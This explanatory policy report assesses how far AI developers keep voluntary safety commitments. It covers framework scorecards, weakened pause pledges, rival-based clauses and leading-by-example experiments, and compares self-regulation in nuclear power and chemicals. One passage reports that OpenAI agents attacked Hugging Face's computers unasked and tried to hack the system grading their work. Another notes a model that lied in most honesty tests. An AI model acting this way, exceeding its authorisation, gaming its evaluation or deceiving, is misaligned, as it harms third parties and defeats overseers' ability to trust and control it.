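A company can publish a framework that leaves out what it agreed to include. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework.

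These criteria ask for much more than the Seoul text does, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic kept a third of its promise. But several of them cover points that the companies agreed to in Seoul:

| What the signatories promised in Seoul | What Stelling and colleagues found in the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | All score below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify |
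| Explain what happens when a model reaches a threshold | Ten of twelve score 50% or more on how they decide whether to go ahead |
| Stop if no safeguard is good enough | Most use phrases such as "may consider" |
| Give someone responsibility for carrying this out | Only Anthropic describes a dedicated executive for it in detail |

The companies have therefore described their procedures fairly well but left out most of what others would need to predict the result. Higher scores seem possible. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In risk governance, where banks and nuclear operators offer plenty of examples to follow, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

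### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than joint promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 headings in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

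| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade in the previous edition | Safety frameworks | Plans for extreme risks | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | Kept |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | Kept |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F | Kept |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D− | D | D− | F | Not kept |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F | Did not sign |
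| xAI | F | D | D | F | Kept late |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F | Not kept |

The Index also records whether companies have put their frameworks into practice. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having mostly done so, based in Anthropic's case on the company's own survey answer. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after Seoul.

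The graders' own views may affect the marks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in their own controls, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable reply to a low mark for safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised. Meta published its own, with provisions for open models.

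### What the scores measure

All three sets of scores depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave no point where they found no public evidence, although only one of the eight White House promises committed companies to publishing anything. A company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

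The scores can also be too generous. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests. Stelling and colleagues mention this, but it didn't lower xAI's score because they scored frameworks, not behaviour. In the White House study, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

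Small differences between companies therefore mean little. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another tracker, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also counted things like safety research. Large differences that appear in more than one study are more believable, such as Anthropic and OpenAI scoring well above xAI in both the study of frameworks and the Index.

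These scores help show which promises outsiders can check. That matters for a shared body because, in the cheating model, a promise that outsiders can't check has a detection rate close to zero. The scores don't measure how likely a company's models are to hurt anyone. They also can't show that a promise changed what a company did, because nobody knows what it would have done without signing.

### How companies rewrote or reinterpreted their frameworks

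A company that writes its own framework can change it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and one of the institute's graders thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

Stelling and colleagues compared old and new versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks line by line. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The next version replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates", and the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In its draft, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version it says only that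 it "may" give them certain documents. The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds.

A company can have good reasons for changes like these. It may learn that its first threshold was badly chosen, or tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public ones. But Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether their changes were justified. Anthropic published a long explanation for its change, so people can at least dispute its reasoning.

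A company can also leave the wording of a promise unchanged but interpret it loosely. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases found by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' policies.

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Under its framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear.
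- In the same month Google upgraded a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgrade scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance". Google first said that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation still applied, and then that it had run extra tests and the upgrade was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher concludes that the upgrade had probably been running on this new model all along.
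- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

The xAI case is the clearest breach of the three, and it is clear only because xAI had committed to a number. The OpenAI case is a real dispute about what a sentence means, and nobody had the authority to settle it before the model went on sale. SAFA's planned jobs include spelling out what existing promises require, which would help here.

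Gallagher also describes how a developer can keep a strong promise from becoming legally enforceable. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, while its fuller policy remained voluntary.

### Clauses about what rivals do

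Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains the reasoning. If a competitor with poor safeguards already offers a dangerous capability, a second model with the same capability adds little to the total risk, and strict safeguards on it achieve little. The brief finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider risk this way.

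The clauses differ in how much they allow. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, it announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic may compare itself with competitors to justify going ahead, but its board and a separate oversight trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role in the decision. Google DeepMind added its clause when it rewrote its framework. Meta's 2025 framework applied its threshold only to a model that would "uniquely" make a disaster possible, which has much the same effect.

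There is a decent case for such clauses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. As in the cheating model, the threat that everyone will stop complying can also deter a company from cheating first.

These clauses are poorly designed as a deterrent, though. A rival that never promised anything can trigger them and has no reason to care if it does. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the condition has been met. GovAI points out that it is very hard for a company to judge a competitor's model capabilities or safeguards from outside, so it could easily wrongly conclude that the condition has been met.

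The argument that total risk stays the same also fails for some harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the damage grows with the number of people using it, whatever other chatbots do. GovAI worries that one careless company could cause many others to lower their safeguards at the same time, or that standards could slip in steps too small to notice. Suppose each of six companies has a 5% chance each year of releasing a model that the others consider poorly protected. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 26%, and one such release could lead the other five to loosen their promises.

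It is debatable whether these clauses break the Seoul commitments. The promise to stop made no exception for rivals' behaviour. But each company could consider "other relevant risk factors" when setting its thresholds, so it could define a threshold that counts only the risk it adds to what rivals have already created. It could then follow its framework while the total risk keeps growing.

### What separates kept promises from broken ones

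Cost partly explains which promises companies kept. Every company reported its models' capabilities and joined a forum, which cost little and may have helped sales. Pausing could cost a great deal, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to do it. But half of the White House signatories showed no sign of paying outsiders to find flaws, which is cheap for companies of this size.

A deadline seems to help. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks in September 2024, five months before the deadline at the Paris summit. There were twelve by May 2025 and still twelve in December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu AI still had none in June 2026. The deadline probably hurried the companies that already meant to publish, but had little effect on the others once it passed, because they faced no consequences for missing it.

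A precise promise makes a breach visible, as xAI's 50% limit did, but doesn't prevent one. Companies may even be more likely to rewrite a precise promise, since Google DeepMind removed the figures and named councils, among other things, from its own. Precision is therefore much more useful when a company can't change the promise alone. The standard for labelling AI-generated files belongs to a coalition, so no single company can rewrite it, which may be one reason why companies did comparatively well on the labelling promise.

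Almost none of these promises included a way for anyone to check them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and names only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to outside reviews. Anthropic's reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. None of the twelve frameworks commits its company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Reviewers also need a standard that the company didn't write. Gallagher expects an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with its thinner document, because it is easy to comply with.

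No study has tested the effects of cost, deadlines, precision and checking separately, and 20 companies would be too few to do it well. Wang and colleagues suggest an easy improvement, that every signatory publish a report within six months on what it did about each promise. Researchers would then not have to guess what a company's silence means. The Accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026, and none of them is for such a report. On this record, most of the six companies will probably hire an auditor on time, but outsiders will find it hard to learn what the auditor examined.

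## Does a company that acts first bring the others along?

When nobody can enforce a joint promise, one developer can still adopt a burdensome safety measure by itself and hope that its rivals will copy it. It doesn't need a shared body or an agreed text, so it can start while SAFA is only a plan. But its rivals gain an advantage as soon as it starts, and it isn't obvious why they would give that up. Economists call acting first in this way "leading by example" and have studied it in theory and in the laboratory.

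### How a sacrifice can persuade

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, distinguishes leadership from authority because people follow a leader voluntarily. He asks why sensible people would follow a leader who has reasons to mislead them. In his model, a team shares what it produces, and only one member knows how much extra effort is worth. The others ignore that member's claims that the project is valuable, because they know the member would say so regardless to make them work hard. But if the informed member works hard first, where everyone can see, the others have better evidence that the project is valuable, because nobody would put much effort into a project they knew to be worthless.

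A frontier developer is in a similar position. It has tested models that nobody outside the company has seen, and it would gain if its rivals slowed down, so they have good reason to discount its warnings. If it delays its own product, they can see it losing money because of the danger it describes.

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, model the idea with two players, a leader and a follower. Each has one unit, worth 1 if kept, and can keep or contribute it. A contributed unit returns an amount m to each player. The value of m is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and only the leader knows which it is.

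| Return on each contribution (m) | Neither contributes | Only the leader contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 each | Leader 0, follower 1 | 0 each |
| 0.75 | 1 each | Leader 0.75, follower 1.75 | 1.5 each |
| 1.5 | 1 each | Leader 1.5, follower 2.5 | 3 each |

Suppose first that the follower can't see what the leader does. The average return on a contribution is 0.75, which is less than 1, so the follower keeps the unit. The leader contributes only when m is 1.5, because otherwise it gains more by keeping the unit. When m is 0.75, both players would be better off if both contributed, but neither does.

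If the follower sees the leader's choice and copies it, the leader is choosing between the "both contribute" and "neither contributes" columns, and should contribute when m is 0.75 or 1.5 but not when it is 0. A follower who sees a contribution can therefore rule out 0. The two remaining values average 1.125, which is more than 1, so the follower does better on average by copying the leader. If the leader keeps the unit, m must be 0, and the follower should keep theirs too.

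The follower does better here by not knowing m. A follower who knew that m was 0.75 would keep their unit, and a leader who expected this would keep theirs too, so each would end up with 1. Because the follower can't tell whether m is 0.75 or 1.5, both contribute and each gets 1.5.

### What the players did

Potters and colleagues had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play this game for 18 rounds, with changing partners. Each player could either keep 40 pence or make a contribution that returned 0, 30 or 60 pence to each of the two players. The leader knew the return, and in half the sessions the follower did too. In only some sessions, the follower saw the leader's choice before choosing.

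| | Follower can't see the leader's choice | Follower sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the leader knows the return** | | |
| Leaders who contribute when m is 0.75 | 15% | 75% |
| Followers who contribute when m is 0.75 | 29% | 64% |
| Total contributions per session, out of 216 | 77 | 117 |
| **Both know the return** | | |
| Leaders who contribute when m is 0.75 | 16% | 27% |
| Followers who contribute when m is 0.75 | 27% | 9% |
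| Total contributions per session, out of 216 | 87 | 81 |

When only the leader knew the return, people behaved much as the theory predicts. Followers copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals, so a leader's contribution raised the follower's chance of contributing by 73 percentage points. At a return of 0.75, a leader who contributes loses 0.25 on their own unit and gains 0.75 if the follower is persuaded, so contributing pays if it raises the follower's chance by more than 33 percentage points. Leaders seem to have expected followers to copy them from the start, since 75% of those facing a return of 0.75 contributed in the first round.

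When both players knew the return, leading by example had no significant effect on total contributions or earnings. At a return of 0.75, followers copied a leader's contribution only a third of the time, just enough for the leader to break even. They never contributed when the leader refused, and leaders refused 73% of the time, so followers contributed less than when they couldn't see the leader's choice.

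For AI companies, this suggests that an example is most persuasive when only the lead developer has seen the danger. After a widely reported incident, rivals already have most of the information. The game also assumes that a contribution is worth the same to both players, whereas a safety measure might pay for itself at a company that sells to banks but not at one that earns its money from advertising. Yu and Kocher (2020) studied groups whose members benefited unequally from cooperating and found that leaders had only a small effect.

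### Leaders who know no more than anyone else

People may also follow a leader because they feel it would be unfair to exploit someone who has already made a sacrifice. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) tested leaders who had no special knowledge and only contributed to a common pool before the others did. Groups with such leaders contributed more than groups without them, and much more if the leader could exclude people.

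Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, tested several other arrangements. Their students stayed in the same groups of four and played the pool game from the Amsterdam experiment on joining. Each point put into the pool again returned 0.4 points to every member, but here each member received 25 points per round. The table shows averages for the first 16 rounds. The figures for groups with no leader and for leaders who could exclude come from the experiment by Güth and colleagues.

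| Arrangement | Average contribution, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No leader | 10.0 |
| Anyone may volunteer to go first | 15.7 |
| The experimenters decide who goes first | 8.7 |
| A fixed leader goes last | 10.9 |
| A fixed leader goes first and can reward one member | 14.2 |
| A fixed leader goes first and can exclude one member from the next round | 20.8 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. The experimenters recorded who had volunteered in each round and made players in new groups lead in the same order. Contributions were 80% higher when leaders volunteered. Perhaps going first shows a willingness to cooperate only when it is voluntary. If the same is true of companies, SAFA would gain less from ordering a member to go first than from having one volunteer.

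Appointed leaders usually help, though. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's *Leading-by-example* pooled the raw data from experiments that chose leaders at random. Players contributed 38% of their points without a leader and 51% with one. Rivas and Sutter's imposed leaders may have failed partly because the role could pass from one player to another. The pooled data show lower contributions when it does, although Güth and colleagues found no significant difference.

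Followers consistently give less than their leader. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, leaders contributed 60% of their points and followers 48%. A separate review, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), found that followers contribute about 79% as much as the leader, so the leader benefits less than they do.

With these averages, each player in Rivas and Sutter's game would end a round with about 30.7 points if there were no leader. With a leader, each follower would get 33.4 and the leader would get 30.4. Leading by example helps the group but barely changes the leader's own score, which fits Eichenseer's finding that few people want to lead.

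The leader's position is also fragile. In the pooled data, each extra point from a leader was associated with about 0.7 more from each follower. A leader who contributes a point gets 0.4 back directly, for a net loss of 0.6. If three followers respond, their contributions return another 3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.84 points to the leader. If only two respond, the leader gets back 0.56 and would have done better to keep the point. The 0.7 figure probably overstates leaders' influence, since some of them were responding to followers who were already generous. A lead developer that needs nearly all its rivals to respond has a problem if Meta has already said it won't join.

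Groups are also reluctant to accept a leader. After round 16, Rivas and Sutter's players voted on whether to allow one for the next four rounds, and a single objection could prevent it. Only 41% of the groups that had relied on volunteers agreed, and 59% did in a second vote four rounds later. In general, the groups that had cooperated least were also the least likely to accept a leader, though they had the most to gain.

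Leading by example may also add little where there are good penalties. Gürerk and colleagues found that rewards and punishments each raised contributions more than leading by example did, and that adding an example to either made no further difference. Leading by example would then matter most when there are almost no penalties, as is the case for AI companies now.

### What Anthropic did first

Anthropic's founders intended the company to lead by example, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the result they hoped for a "race to the top" on safety. The most visible attempt was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on his website on 12 September 2026, which called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable.

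Amodei gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They had also tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

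He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
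3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with due attention to the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, giving outside evaluators access, regardless of what its rivals did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes this access as permanent. The second and third steps depend on others, so the company acted first on inspection but did not promise to slow down alone.

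Amodei did not propose to stop training models. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

Accepting inspection is a sensible first step, even though it is a smaller sacrifice than a delay. In the experiments, every follower saw exactly what the leader had given, whereas AI companies see mostly announcements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. If rivals believe those evaluators, they will also be able to see any larger sacrifice that Anthropic makes later. Whether rivals should believe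 the evaluators depends partly on who pays them.

### Who followed

OpenAI followed most closely. Sam Altman promised the same access on the same day, but it is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced him. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he said that pacing had already been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Both companies were also under the same public pressure. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that four days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Members of both main parties responded to his posts. OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face attack, so it might have made a similar promise anyway.

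Elon Musk's support was weaker. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he replied "Dario is right" but endorsed no particular policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from a dangerous product but do little about AI improving itself inside a company. Mark Zuckerberg, as described earlier, rejected a coordinated slowdown altogether.

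Two and a half weeks later, all six signatories of the White House Accord agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up essay from November, counts this as a similar step across the industry. It is similar, but an auditor that a company may choose, with no set method and no guaranteed access, is much less demanding than a permanent on-site team. The companies that followed gave less than the leader, as followers do in laboratory experiments. The White House arranged the Accord, so Anthropic can take only part of the credit.

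Amodei doesn't rely on example alone. In his September essay he asks governments to make the other developers match Anthropic's first step, and in the November one he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. By then Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and Amodei listed further voluntary actions as first steps towards following the proposed law.

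He also describes a way of influencing rivals that isn't in Hermalin's model. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The rivals copy it because they lose recruits without it, not because they have learned anything about the danger. Losing recruits reduces what they gain by being careless.

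Acting first could work well for practices that job candidates can see and care about. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may mention a safety practice to get the job, because they know Anthropic wants people who share its outlook. Other companies may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

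### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Seven months before the September essay, Anthropic had withdrawn a much more demanding commitment, its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company removed this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

In his November essay, Amodei makes a general case against pausing, though he doesn't discuss the February revision. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". This is still a promise of a kind, but it depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't inspect. They could at least in principle examine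 the safeguards that the old promise depended on.

The February and September decisions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to slow down only when its rivals do. That position is reasonable in an assurance game, where a company does worst by holding back alone, and it is a good reason to want a shared body. But a company that intended to cheat would say the same thing, so a promise to pause even if rivals did not would have been far better evidence of good faith.

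Setting an example and then withdrawing it may also do more harm than never setting one. In the Nottingham experiment, followers copied a leader's refusal to contribute more reliably than a contribution. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic may have influenced them, but they faced the same competition and could easily have reached the same decision on their own.

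Critics made the withdrawal part of a public campaign in November. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that serve its interests, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The company did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment.

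The signatories agree on little else. According to Mint, they include people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up. The Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow signed, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. Some may have commercial reasons for disliking Anthropic, but that can't explain why everyone signed.

Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did drop the pledge to pause, and there is good evidence that it is using AI to build AI. Mint reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about this process while presenting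 it to investors as a competitive advantage. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but a company can support regulation and still object to a particular clause.

Critics accuse Anthropic of racing, and it replies that it has to be near the front to influence the other companies. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he admits it has made many mistakes. He also accepts that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. The critics and the company therefore agree on more of the facts than the tone of the statement suggests, but they disagree about whether Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety is worth the extra speed.

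### Does a lead developer have to be ahead?

A company with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the strongest team likewise takes more care the further ahead it is. If a company that is behind asks everyone to slow down, its rivals will suspect that it wants time to catch up, and if it slows down alone, they may not even notice. In Hermalin's terms, the front runner has more to lose from a delay, so its delay is more convincing.

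People have the opposite suspicion about front runners. A leading developer might want strict rules because it can afford to follow them and smaller competitors can't. It might also want everyone to stop while it is ahead. In the September essay, Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This gives companies a good reason to accept the plan, but it also means a front runner gives up little by proposing it.

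The experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that calling for caution could help the two companies win political influence and attract investors before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

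OpenAI's reply is the more persuasive of the two because a pause in training costs money, and a longer pause costs more. Rivals learn from a sacrifice only if a company that saw no danger wouldn't make it. Suppose that letting evaluators in costs a company 1 in lost secrecy and staff time but earns it 2 from reassured customers and investors. The company would let them in whether or not it saw a danger, so its rivals would learn nothing. They would learn a good deal if it delayed a model at a cost of 10.

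Amodei thinks that leading by example works best for the company in front but still works to some extent for one that is behind. Mowshowitz sees this as an argument against Anthropic's strategy. He argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to race for first, and that racing pushes its rivals to go faster. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so he doubts that other companies gain much by copying them.

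How far ahead a company must be for others to follow it probably depends on the safety measure. A developer in fourth place can admit evaluators or publish its incidents as easily as the leader can, and rivals can copy it just as easily. But if a company without a large lead delayed a powerful model for months, it would lose its position before others had time to follow. According to NPR, Anthropic and OpenAI make the most capable AI systems. If they are about level, neither can wait for long unless the other does too.

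## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Competing companies in other industries have often gone further than setting an example and created a joint body with rules. Some of these bodies are decades old, so their results are easier to judge than those of anything the AI companies have built. Nuclear power, chemicals, stockbroking and social media offer four quite different cases. Government regulators backed the bodies in nuclear power and stockbroking, while those in chemicals and social media had to rely mostly on persuasion.

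### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The chief executives of America's nuclear utilities concluded that they could deal with the technical and regulatory problems better together than separately, according to the presentation *Oil & Gas Operational Reliability & Safety*. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which worked alongside the existing government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

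The best-known study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards, and gives INPO much of the credit. The title refers to the risk the utilities shared after Three Mile Island that another bad accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them.

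A careful utility has reason to worry about careless ones. In a hypothetical industry of 50 utilities, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is about 39.5%. A utility that cuts its own risk to zero lowers this only to 38.9%, so it has much more to gain from making the other 49 safer.

INPO's main tool is the plant visit. Roughly every two years it sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities, to watch how it is run. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and gives its findings to the utility in private. The secrecy makes it easier for staff to speak openly, but the plant's neighbours don't learn the rating.

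The ratings do reach the people whose opinion a utility's chief executive probably cares about. INPO holds an annual conference for the industry's top managers, and Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session where the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. The executive whose plant comes last is in the room with the others. This penalty falls only on the poor performer and does almost no harm to the other members, unlike the collapse of an agreement in the cheating model.

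Utilities also face financial pressure. They buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they jointly own. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A utility could in theory leave INPO, but it would then have to find another insurer willing to cover a nuclear plant.

INPO's first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the USS Nautilus, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine, so plant managers could hardly claim that he didn't understand reactors. He came from the Navy rather than from one of the utilities that INPO had to judge, which probably made its criticism easier to accept. It's impossible to say how much of INPO's influence came from Wilkinson, because the visits and rankings started at the same time as he did, when the industry had just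 had a serious fright.

The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how slowly this pressure could work. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems "longstanding", according to TMIA's *Peach Bottom Chronology*, a record kept by a local campaign group. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's second president, Zack Pate, then sharply criticised the management of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president and chairman both left in 1988.

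INPO had therefore identified the decline 27 months before the shutdown. Good inspections were not enough, because the utility could read a damning private report and carry on as before. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect after the government closed the plant and the company was losing money every day.

INPO could also bring in the regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), which compares INPO with the chemical industry's programme, reports that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one of these cases the NRC had ordered a shutdown. The paper quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to involve the NRC, but every utility knew that it could.

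INPO may not deserve all the credit for this success. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had strong motives to improve without anyone's help. Since all the nuclear utilities joined INPO, Rees had no non-members to compare them with. Interviews can show how managers thought INPO influenced them, but not what accident rates would have been without it. The utilities also had an advantage that few industries share, because government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a rival.

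### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies had a similar problem with their shared reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control, and gives the chemical industry as an example.

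In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or, King and Lenox suggest, by using less paper in its offices.

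Responsible Care was run by the association's board, which was made up of chemical executives, and had no independent head with power over the members. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. Instead, it offered help to slow members, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

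### What King and Lenox measured

King and Lenox asked whether such a programme could work without penalties. It might work if members embarrassed one another into improving, came to share new values, or learned better methods at the association's many meetings. But a company might also join to improve its reputation and then do very little.

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories have had to report their emissions since 1987. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

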